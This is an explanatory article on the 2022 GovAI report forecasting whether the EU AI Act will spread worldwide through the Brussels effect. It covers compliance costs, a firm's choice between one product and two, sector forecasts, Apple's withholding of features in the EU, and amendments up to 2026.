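# Will the EU AI Act shape AI rules worldwide? The 2022 GovAI report on the Brussels effect

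## What is the Brussels effect, and what did the report try to predict?

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. In August 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). The report tried to predict whether this would happen with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a draft. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it likely that companies would follow parts of the Act outside the EU, and expected this especially of large American technology companies selling systems that the Act calls "high-risk". They also thought it likely that other governments would copy parts of the Act. They considered the EU more likely than the United States or China to set AI rules for everyone else.

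Charlotte Siegmann was then a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Markus Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy. They contributed equally and randomised the order of their names.

### Bradford's idea and the wider version of it

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the effect in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, the theory began as an explanation of why businesses often meet EU requirements even in markets with more permissive laws. Bradford's explanation is mainly commercial. A firm that has to change its product to keep its European customers may find it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere than to make two versions. This gives the EU what Bradford calls "unilateral power to regulate global markets" (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business'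 *EU AI Act*). The effect requires five conditions, including a large EU market and rules stricter than those elsewhere.

The Brussels effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules in places whose own law does not require it, and de jure when other jurisdictions adopt rules because of the EU's. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives an example of each. On the de facto side, a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found that 58% of popular websites offered people in the United States both the GDPR's right to have their data erased and its right to take it elsewhere. On the de jure side, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules by the time the report came out.

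The de jure form is harder to establish because two similar laws may both draw on the same earlier source. For instance, many countries have rules resembling the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but some scholars credit Convention 108, an earlier Council of Europe treaty that influenced the directive.

Siegmann and Anderljung use "Brussels effect" more loosely than Bradford. They include partial diffusion, and diffusion that market forces don't drive. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), uses the narrower sense, in which the EU sets worldwide standards alone and through the pull of its 450 million consumers. Engler had no doubt that the Act would affect AI systems around the world and inspire similar laws, but he still called its Brussels effect "limited". The two forecasts therefore differ partly because they use different definitions, and the wider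 definition is easier to satisfy.

### The draft of April 2021

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council of member governments then began amending it. The report's predictions concern the Commission's draft, which sorted AI systems by how likely they were to harm particular people and placed heavier duties on riskier systems.

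| Level of risk | What the draft covered | What it required | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal or exploitative techniques; social scoring by or for public authorities; live remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions | A ban | €30 million or 6% of global turnover |
| High | AI in certain regulated products; uses in eight sensitive areas | A conformity assessment against a set of requirements | €20 million or 4%; the higher figures above for breaches of the data rules |
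| Limited | Chatbots; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | €20 million or 4% |
| Minimal | Everything else | Nothing, though voluntary codes of conduct were available | None |

A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an outside safety check under one of 12 EU product laws. The main cases were medical devices, toys and machinery. It could also be high-risk if it served a listed use in one of eight areas: biometric identification and categorisation, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. The Commission could later add uses within those areas. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the employment category would cover nearly every gig-economy company, such as Uber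 and Deliveroo, as well as software for hiring and shift scheduling.

The provider of a high-risk system would have to:

- run a risk management system, which means finding risks, reducing them by design and telling users about those that remain;
- control the quality of the data for training, validation and testing;
- write technical documentation;
- keep records of the system's operation;
- explain to users how the system functions;
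- build in human oversight, so that a person can understand the system's limits and monitor it;
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to tampering with the training data;
- go on monitoring the system after sale.

Before it could be sold in the EU, the system would have to pass a conformity assessment against these requirements and carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. For most of the listed uses, the provider would do the assessment itself.

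Some of the draft's wording was clearly going to change. It required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and Microsoft, Google and Facebook objected that this was sometimes impossible. By early 2022 the French presidency of the Council had proposed requiring this only "to the best extent possible". A forecast of whether firms would also follow this rule outside the EU depended a good deal on which version was adopted.

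### What compliance would cost

The more a rule costs, the less reason a company has to follow it where it doesn't have to, so the argument depends partly on the cost estimates. The main estimate is 6 to 10% of investment in a high-risk system. It adds two estimates from the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021): 4 to 5% for meeting the requirements and 2 to 5% for proving that they are met.

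In its full impact assessment, the European Commission bases the 4 to 5% figure on an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It puts the cost of compliance at €2,763 for work on data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information for users, or just over €10,000 in all. The Commission assumes that firms would do about a third of this work anyway, which leaves €6,000 to €7,000. A review of the paperwork by an outside body adds €3,000 to €7,500.

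According to the impact assessment, the 2 to 5% part of the headline 6 to 10% figure applies in full only to stand-alone systems that need a new outside check. The only such systems are those for remote biometric identification in public spaces. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the 6 to 10% as a theoretical maximum that assumes no firm already meets any of the requirements. That assumption holds for the €10,000 figure, but the 4 to 5% already includes a deduction for normal business practice.

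The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written by outside contractors, gives a higher figure of up to 17% of development costs. The gap seems to come from what each document counts. The impact assessment leaves out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, on the ground that any competent firm already pays for these, and €7,764 for human oversight, which the system's user pays for. Adding both back and dropping the deduction brings the total to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, also note that the Commission excluded some cost categories, and they advise treating the two documents as separate sources.

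Both percentages are poor guides for some firms, because high-risk providers also need a quality management system, meaning company-wide procedures for controlling how products are made. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the supporting study, estimated that building one from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, which is more than the model AI system itself costs. Only a firm without such procedures pays the full amount, so the burden is heaviest for small newcomers and lightest for established multinationals, which are the firms that could spread EU rules abroad.

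Estimates of how many systems would incur these costs were largely guesswork. According to the impact assessment, high-risk uses are exceptional, so "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications should qualify. Siegmann and Anderljung restate this as 5 to 15% of the EU AI market. The supporting study seems to have assumed that high-risk systems accounted for 10% of AI investment. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the study acknowledged the real proportion was unknown.

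### From the draft to the law in force

Siegmann and Anderljung expected negotiations to take another one to two years, and they did. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The bans applied first, from 2 February 2025.

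The adopted Act's largest addition to the 2021 draft is a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can be used for many tasks. The duties cover transparency and, for the most capable models, what EUbusiness summarises as "possible systemic risks". They have applied since 2 August 2025. Siegmann and Anderljung, who mostly call these models "foundation models", had allowed for such an amendment.

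In 2021 the European Commission assumed that technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to meet the high-risk requirements, would be ready within three to four years. But the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, and the Commission concluded that the high-risk rules could not sensibly start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

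The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

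The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's substance. Machinery was one of the product groups for which the report expected an effect abroad. The Omnibus removes it from the Act's main high-risk regime and instructs the Commission to add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

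As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk requirements do not yet bind anyone. The report's most confident predictions depend on those requirements.

### Why the authors asked, and what they set aside

If EU rules spread, mistakes in them spread too, and "getting the regulation right would become a matter of global importance", as Siegmann and Anderljung put it. They wanted to know how valuable it was to work on AI policy in Brussels. They already thought it likely that EU rules would affect advanced AI at least inside the EU, and that outside effort could improve those rules. The value of the work also depended partly on whether the rules would spread beyond the EU, and they were unsure about that.

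Outside the report, its two authors said they thought a strong Brussels effect would be good, with perhaps 75% confidence. Their main reason was that competition may lead governments and companies to weaken safety measures for fear of falling behind. A strong Brussels effect reduces this pressure by making it more profitable to follow the stricter rule and by bringing different countries' rules closer together. However, a regime that has spread everywhere is harder to correct if it proves inadequate, and it may crowd out a better one that nobody has tried yet. They also worried that the effect might reach American companies more than Chinese ones. They were more confident that improving the EU's rules was worthwhile than that spreading them was.

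Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that their forecast mostly does not consider how amendments to the Commission's draft would change the odds of a Brussels effect. It also largely leaves two other EU laws to other researchers: the Digital Services Act, which deals with content on large online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the dominant ones. This is a sizeable omission, since they also acknowledge that these two laws could do more than the AI Act to change how big technology companies deploy AI in Europe.

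The wording of the predictions makes them hard to score. The report's summary table labels an effect abroad "likely" for AI in regulated products, "plausibly" for worker management software, and "perhaps" for remote biometric identification. This ranks the cases by likelihood, but "likely" could mean 60% or 90%, and the table does not specify how many companies would have to change their products for a prediction to count as right.

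## Why would a company follow EU rules where it does not have to?

In Bradford's account, a company follows EU rules elsewhere when making one strict version of its product is cheaper than making two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung break this choice into two decisions. When the EU introduces a stricter rule, the company first decides whether to keep selling there. If it stays, it has to build a compliant product, and it then decides whether to sell that product in the rest of the world too (non-differentiation) or keep a separate, non-compliant version for those markets (differentiation). A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays in the EU and chooses non-differentiation.

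In practice, a company decides whether to stay in the EU market at the same time as it decides whether to follow EU rules elsewhere. It will stay if either following the rules everywhere or following them only in the EU is more profitable than leaving, even if the other option would lose money.

### The second decision as an inequality

Once a company has decided to stay, its choice depends on what it would earn and spend outside the EU. Five amounts matter:

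- N is its revenue outside the EU from the non-compliant version.
- C is its revenue outside the EU from the compliant version.
- V is the variable compliance cost, meaning the added cost of serving customers outside the EU in the way that EU rules require.
- D is the duplication cost of building and maintaining two versions.
- O is the other costs of a separate version, such as meeting and documenting foreign requirements separately and working out which customers are in the EU.

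The company sells the compliant version everywhere if

C − V > N − D − O

or, rearranged,

D + O > (N − C) + V.

The left side is what the company saves by not keeping a second version. The right side is the revenue it loses abroad plus the cost of extending compliance there. The fixed cost of EU compliance appears on neither side because the company has already paid it by staying in the EU market. The estimate that compliance adds 6 to 10% to investment in a high-risk system therefore matters mainly to the first decision, whether to stay. The second decision, whether to extend compliance abroad, depends more on how much of that cost recurs with each new customer.

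In an invented example, suppose a company's hiring software earns €100m a year outside the EU. The compliant version would earn €97m there because some customers find it slower, and it would add €4m in variable costs. The other costs, O, are zero.

| € million, outside the EU | One compliant version | Two versions, trained separately | Two versions, different interface only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 97 | 100 | 100 |
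| Variable compliance cost | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplication cost | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| What remains | 93 | 90 | 99.5 |

The company does better to comply everywhere if making a separate version for the EU would cost more than €7m, as it would if that version needed its own training. If the two versions differ only in their interface, the cost is below €7m and the company does better to split them.

Companies with larger sales outside the EU have more reason to build a separate version for those markets, because lost revenue and variable costs grow with sales while the cost of training a second model stays roughly the same. If the company's sales outside the EU doubled, the break-even point would rise to €14m, and a separate version would be worth its €10m cost.

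### Five factors

Siegmann and Anderljung group the influences on both decisions into five factors, adapted from Bradford's five conditions. They expand her market-size condition to include how international the market is and how few firms dominate it. They also break regulatory capacity and inelasticity into several components. They turn her last condition, that compliance be "indivisible", into a comparison between the cost of one product and the cost of two.

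**Market properties.** A large EU market gives companies a reason to stay, and a large EU share of the world market gives them a reason to sell the compliant version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the AI market in three ways. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%, though this figure includes some countries outside the EU. The Commission assumed that the EU's share of AI would match its share of software and arrived at 22%. The EU's share of world GDP was 15%. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that the EU's share of the AI market is at least 15%, but they give "5 to 20%" when they sum up the same argument. The 5% is lower than all three estimates and may be a slip.

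Only companies that sell in several regions can spread EU rules abroad. EU chemicals regulation changed products elsewhere because the chemicals trade is global, while EU metals regulation did not, because most metals firms sell regionally. It also helps if a market has only a few large firms, since they can all adopt the same policy without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage. For example, Google and Facebook both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

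Multinationals dominate AI as a whole, but the markets for many of the Act's high-risk uses are much more local. Governments buy the systems for border control, policing and the courts, and may prefer domestic suppliers. Credit scoring differs between countries because financial rules do. A 15% share of the whole AI market is therefore weak evidence about the markets the high-risk rules cover.

An EU rule can change products abroad only if it demands something that foreign law does not. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, partly because the political scientist David Vogel had found that American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were generally stricter than the EU's from the 1960s to the 1990s, but that EU rules then became stricter.

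The report's polling evidence is less convincing. In 2019, 64% of Europeans in one poll said that the EU had regulated the big technology companies too little, while 48% of Americans in another wanted more regulation, but the two polls asked different questions. When pollsters asked both groups whether robots and AI need careful management, 88% of Europeans and 82% of Americans said they do.

Stricter rules also make the Brussels effect less likely. They usually cost more to follow and may make the product less attractive, which raises both terms on the right side of the inequality.

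**Regulatory capacity** covers regulators' expertise, the consistency of rules across member states, the power to punish, and the advantage of legislating first. Clear rules cost less to follow. Enforcement matters because a company that can safely ignore a rule in the EU has no compliant product to sell elsewhere.

The draft Act's fines were large enough to worry any company, and regulators had shown under the GDPR that they would impose fines. They issued an estimated 91 in the law's first year and 990 in total by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But enforcement was slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where Google and Facebook have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

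Staffing for the AI Act looked even thinner. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 extra people, while the larger data protection authorities employ hundreds. The authorities enforcing the AI Act would also have no duty to investigate complaints from the public.

Legislating first helps the EU's rules spread because other governments then have a reason to keep their laws compatible, and because companies have already paid to comply with the EU's version. Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 weakens the second reason, because companies may not yet have paid to comply with them.

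**Inelastic demand and supply.** Demand is inelastic if customers keep buying when a product gets more expensive or worse, and supply is inelastic if companies keep selling when profits fall. Ordinary consumers in the EU have little choice, because they won't move abroad to get a better chatbot. Businesses have more choice. For example, a manufacturer could build its next factory elsewhere if the EU's rules on AI in machinery became too burdensome.

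Outside the EU, a compliant product competes with non-compliant ones, so customers can easily switch. A company's reason to comply there therefore depends largely on whether customers see compliance as a sign of quality. Buyers often cannot judge an AI system's safety or fairness even after using it, so a trusted label could help them. The CE mark already has this role in Australia and New Zealand, but buyers in other regions may not accept a higher price or fewer features in exchange for such a label.

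Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists' estimates that the average AI company has a profit margin of 50 to 60%. They suggest that a 10% rise in costs could reduce this to 40 to 50%, but the loss would be smaller. A company with a 50% margin spends 50 cents for every euro of sales. If its costs rise by 10% and its prices stay the same, it spends 55 cents and keeps a 45% margin. A company that starts at 60% keeps 56%. Companies this profitable would have little reason to leave the EU over such a rise. However, many AI companies make no profit, and small firms have fewer sales over which to spread fixed costs. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that such companies might launch elsewhere first and come to the EU later.

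**The cost of differentiation.** The fifth factor is the cost of keeping two versions, which for AI depends largely on when in development they have to separate.

### Early forking

A developer designs an AI system, collects data, trains a model, often adapts it to a particular use, tests it, and puts an interface on top. A rule can force the EU version to diverge at any of these stages. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the beginning "early forking."

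A rule on training data is the clearest case. If the existing data set is not representative enough, the company may have to collect new data and retrain the model. If it also keeps the old version, it has to run two lines of development, each with its own data, computing and engineers. It also loses economies of scale, because a large model is expensive to train but comparatively cheap to offer to one more customer. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and the computing power used for the most advanced models had been doubling about every six months.

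A company may instead follow EU rules only in Europe, as Tesla did after a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance. Tesla used a software update to limit what its Autopilot system could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Only the software settings had to differ, so Tesla had little reason to extend the limits to other countries. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is similarly easy to show only in Europe.

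The same requirement can make the EU and non-EU versions split early or late in development, depending on how developers can meet it. They may be able to make a biased model compliant by filtering its output or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on selected examples. The split then comes late, and keeping two versions is cheap. If they have to retrain the model from the start, the split comes early. Siegmann and Anderljung regard which case applies as largely an empirical question, and the answer can change as techniques improve.

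Early forking also does not guarantee a single global product. Some compliance costs grow with the number of users, as in content moderation, for which Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people in 2021. If human oversight of AI systems needs staff in similar proportion, V may be large enough to outweigh even a high duplication cost. A company that already sells different versions in different regions has less to save by merging them. The draft also required data to reflect the "specific geographical" setting in which a system would be used. If regulators took this to mean training only on European data, companies would have to build a separate European model, which would give them less reason to follow the rule elsewhere.

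### The GDPR as a precedent

The main evidence that technology companies extend EU rules in this way comes from the GDPR. Colvin found that in 2019, 58% of popular websites gave Americans two of its rights, even though the United States has no general federal privacy law. This alone does not show that the GDPR was the cause, because California passed a similar privacy law in 2018 and some websites may have been preparing for that. A website can also offer these rights without handling requests well.

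Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, and multinational clients pressed Australian software firms with no European customers to do the same. But when WhatsApp made a privacy update compulsory in January 2021, it applied some of the most criticised parts only to users outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung themselves doubt how far the GDPR precedent carries over to AI. Rules on collecting and managing data apply at the start of development, so a company that wants separate EU and non-EU versions has to split them early, and the cost of compliance is mostly fixed. The GDPR also covers any website that offers services to people in the EU, a wider reach than the AI Act's. These features may account for much of the GDPR's influence on companies. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the effect less apparent for AI than it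 was for the EU's rules on e-commerce and social media.

### When companies hold products back

The model assumes that a product that satisfies EU law also satisfies every other country's law, a simplification that Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge. This is often untrue. China, India and Indonesia require companies to store or process some data inside the country, so part of the system has to be separate whatever the EU does. If two countries' rules conflict outright, no single product can satisfy both, however high the duplication cost.

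A de facto effect also requires companies to offer a compliant product in the EU. Apple has repeatedly declined to do so with new AI features. In June 2024 it held back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, summarising and making images, along with two functions for sharing and controlling screens. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. Apple said this could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, rejected this explanation and, according to PocketGamer.biz, called the decision a "stunning" declaration that Apple was disabling competition.

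That delay proved temporary, but others followed. In 2025 Apple left the EU out when it launched live translation through its AirPods earphones, and again blamed the Digital Markets Act, according to iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features*. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that regulators accepted none of the company's proposals. These included a rollout over 18 months, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), which adds that Apple gave no launch date. The EU in turn blamed Apple, ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports. Europe was not the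 only market that Apple treated separately, as users in China would also have to wait, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026).

These cases all come from Apple, which had an interest in blaming the law. They also don't test the AI Act, since Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act each time. But they show an option that the two-step model leaves out, which is to stay in the market and withhold a feature. Apple kept selling iPhones in the EU without the new assistant instead of building a compliant version for them, while planning to offer the same assistant to Europeans on Mac computers. Withholding one feature costs a company far less than leaving a market of 450 million people, so the size of the market gives companies less reason to comply than it seems to. And a company that never builds a compliant version can't offer it in other countries.

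Siegmann and Anderljung suspected that companies would not voluntarily follow much of the Digital Markets Act outside the EU. They reasoned that treating Europe differently could be cheap, and that the practices the law restricts could be valuable enough to keep elsewhere.

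## Which AI products did the report expect to follow EU rules worldwide, and have they?

Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction is that companies will follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI in other markets too. Nobody can test this yet, because those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some of their other predictions concern rules that already apply, and the best evidence so far comes from general-purpose models.

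| Part of the Act | Forecast in the report's summary table | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Likely, if the requirements are new | Duties start in August 2028; machinery now falls under a separate law |
| Worker management | Plausibly | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Remote biometrics and legal technology | Perhaps | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Credit, education, infrastructure, policing | Likely not | Duties start in December 2027 |
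| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Duties apply; some global practice, cause disputed |
| Chatbot and deepfake disclosure | Likely for some | Duties apply since August 2026; too early to judge |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps | Applies since February 2025; little sign of an effect |
| Bans on social scoring and live biometrics | Likely not | Apply since February 2025 |

In their executive summary, Siegmann and Anderljung call a Brussels effect "particularly likely" for certain worker management systems and certain legal technology, but in the detailed discussion they are "unsure" about worker management and "less confident" about legal technology. The discussion's more cautious wording is the better guide to their views because it comes with their reasons.

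### Medical devices and other regulated products

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that medical devices would follow EU rules worldwide. Companies tend to make one device for the whole world and design it to meet both EU and US rules, because these are the strictest and meeting them opens most other markets. Much of the development cost goes on studies of safety and efficacy, so a second version that needed its own studies would be very expensive. The prediction applies only if the Act requires something that device law does not already require.

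Alex Engler's June 2022 Brookings analysis reached a similar conclusion. It compared production to a conveyor belt, where a second version of a product needs a second belt with its own testing. But Engler doubted that the EU would set the rules alone. Foreign manufacturers already sell in Europe, and they can influence the technical standards because European standards bodies work closely with international ones.

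Engler and Anderljung debated the question in November 2022 at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, which published the discussion as *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*. Engler said that the United States makes more medical technology than any other country and that the EU is its largest export market, so American firms and officials work hard to influence any European standard. He also expected the EU's recent overhaul of its medical device law to matter more than the AI Act. Anderljung had suggested that they might agree on the facts and differ only in how they summarised them, which seems about right for products. Both expected companies to sell one compliant product worldwide, and Engler conceded that whether to call this a Brussels effect was a matter of definition.

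Machinery was a weaker case because factories can move. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected an effect for cars and aircraft, since their development costs are large and mostly fixed, but only if the EU later wrote the Act's requirements into the separate laws for those sectors. The draft did not impose them directly. Engler's analysis lists aviation and vehicles among the affected products but doesn't make this distinction.

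### Hiring software and platforms

Siegmann and Anderljung saw reasons both for and against expecting worker management systems to follow EU rules worldwide. Hiring software attracts bad publicity, as Amazon found when reporters revealed that its CV-screening tool favoured men, and a company might follow the strictest rules everywhere to avoid that. But compliance might make the software less effective. The traits that predict a good employee may also differ between regions, in which case companies would train separate models anyway.

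Engler's main contribution was to distinguish AI built into connected platforms from AI sold as localised software. LinkedIn's systems for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from the whole network of users, so Engler, writing for Brookings, expected changes made for the EU to affect the entire platform. By contrast, a firm that builds hiring models for individual employers already makes a different model for each job opening, often for a particular language and local law, so it can follow EU rules only for its European models.

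Siegmann and Anderljung accepted the LinkedIn argument only for cases where compliance means changing the underlying model, because a platform could add human oversight or filter a model's output for European users alone. In the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate, Anderljung said that an effect was much more likely if Uber used one system to allocate rides everywhere than if it already used several. Engler largely agreed, though neither knew how many systems Uber used.

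Engler also raised the less clear-cut possibility that a company selling staff-management software to multinationals might build a compliant version but charge more for using it in the EU. Clients elsewhere could then choose the cheaper version, so the rule would reach only those willing to pay for the compliant one.

### Uses expected to stay local

Siegmann and Anderljung expected little effect in the mostly local markets for credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and policing. They allowed for one important exception where governments buy their systems from global vendors.

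There is some evidence that the market for police AI is less regional than the forecast assumed. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) notes that the American company Palantir supplies AI software to police in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The article comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants lighter EU rules, and it aims to show that the Act burdens American firms, but that position has little bearing on who Palantir's customers are. The customer list does not show whether Palantir will sell a version built for EU rules to police elsewhere, and the company's duties under the Act have not begun.

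Biometrics and legal technology were in the "perhaps" group for a different reason. Both are sensitive enough that customers may want proof that the products are trustworthy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that law firms might demand the strictest available standard, even though the high-risk category covers software for courts but not the software that private law firms use.

### Which requirements would travel

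Some requirements also seemed more likely to spread than others. Documentation seemed likely to spread because a company that has described a system's accuracy and likely failures for European customers can give the same document to others at almost no cost. Work on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity often changes the underlying model, so everyone who uses it benefits. Siegmann and Anderljung thought risk management would spread because most of the cost is in setting it up and companies usually run it centrally.

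Engler disagreed about the last of these. In the debate, Engler said a hiring-software firm might well keep its records the same way everywhere but skip risk management and human oversight outside the EU, because nobody would be "holding our feet to the fire." The disagreement depends on whether a company pays for compliance once or for each model. Extending a single risk management system abroad is cheap, but a company that has to assess every model separately, and builds a new one for every job advertisement, pays each time.

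Risk management requirements could also affect products elsewhere even if companies follow them only in Europe. If monitoring in Europe reveals a fault, a company may feel obliged to fix it in America too, because a US court could conclude that the company knew about it. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the same fear might instead lead companies to separate their European and American products, and the teams that monitor them, so that a fault in one is not evidence of a fault in the other.

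According to the report, rules on training data were also likely to spread, unless they pushed companies to train on European data. The adopted Act softened the demand for error-free data but kept the requirement that data take into account the geographical setting in which a system will operate. It presumes that a system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. This gives companies a reason to build a separate European model, though it doesn't require one.

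### Chatbots and deepfakes

Engler expected nearly all websites with chatbots to tell users worldwide that they are talking to one. Adding a notice is easy, so a company would have no reason to build a separate chatbot for Europeans. He made an exception for smartphone apps, because many companies already publish different apps in different countries.

Siegmann and Anderljung drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They reasoned that a notice that is easy to add is also easy to show only to visitors with EU internet addresses. They expected disclosure to spread only if customers outside Europe value it, or would resent a company that is open with Europeans but not with them. Theirs is the better argument about cost, but it overlooks that a company that gains nothing by hiding the notice from other visitors may not bother to do so.

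A 2018 California law offered a possible precedent. It requires websites with more than ten million American visitors a month to disclose certain bots. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that this covers about the 80 most popular sites. They looked for evidence that companies had extended the disclosure beyond California but found no published evaluation. The California law is also narrower than the EU's, because it covers only bots that mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

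The EU's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), they matter to companies outside the EU that offer chatbots or content generation to clients inside it. The four months since then are too short a period to settle the disagreement, and companies that show a notice in America may by now be doing so as much because of state law as because of EU law.

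The adopted Act also goes further than the draft that both sides analysed. The draft required those who publish deepfakes to label them. The final version also requires the makers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. This duty has a better chance of spreading than the chatbot notice. A company may build the mark into the system itself, and restricting it to Europe would then be less convenient than hiding a line of text elsewhere. Images also cross borders after they are made. However, Google was already watermarking AI images in 2023, before the EU required it.

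### Bans and liability

A company usually responds to a ban by no longer selling the product in Europe, so it has no EU-compliant version to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a ban could still have an effect outside Europe if a company redesigned its product worldwide to avoid the ban, or if the ban made the product disreputable elsewhere. They mention that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM stopped offering facial recognition to American police in 2020, but this happened before the draft Act and so cannot be a result of it.

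Siegmann and Anderljung were most interested in the proposed ban on manipulation. They thought that if it covered the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, companies might rebuild those algorithms for everyone. They doubted that the ban's ambiguous wording would survive lobbying, but it largely did. The adopted ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, but only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

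There is little sign that developers have built the bans into their models. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps* describes tests in which leading models produced outputs that conflicted with several prohibitions, including those on exploiting vulnerable people and on recognising emotions at work. These are test results, not court findings. But if a model breaks a ban when a European tests it, its developer can hardly be applying that ban worldwide.

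Siegmann and Anderljung declined to make a firm prediction about liability rules, which determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. They had found no evidence that the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive had changed companies' behaviour abroad, and the Commission had not yet published its proposals. A company can also respond to liability by buying insurance or raising prices, neither of which makes its product safer.

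The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, a month after the report came out, but withdrew it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but it covers only products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so its effects are not yet known.

### General-purpose AI models

Siegmann and Anderljung described four routes by which the developer of a general-purpose model might end up meeting the high-risk requirements, and might then do so worldwide:

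- The Act itself might impose duties on the developer.
- Customers might demand compliance by contract. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to document how that model was trained, and may need the developer's help.
- Compliance might improve the developer's reputation.
- The developer might sell the model directly for a high-risk use.

In 2022, EU governments were still debating how the Act should treat general-purpose AI systems. A Slovenian proposal would have exempted these systems unless their makers intended them for high-risk uses, while a French one would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was plausible under rules like the French proposal. They also noted that companies could easily avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already barred customers from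 using it to decide who qualified for credit, jobs or housing.

Engler told the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung audience that the governments' approach was "deeply confused". He argued that standards for a model with thousands of possible uses would not necessarily make any particular high-risk use safer, and that most of the responsibility should fall on the company that decides how to use the model. Anderljung agreed that generality was probably the wrong target. He focused instead on the model's place in the supply chain, where one developer's poor security could harm everyone who builds on its work.

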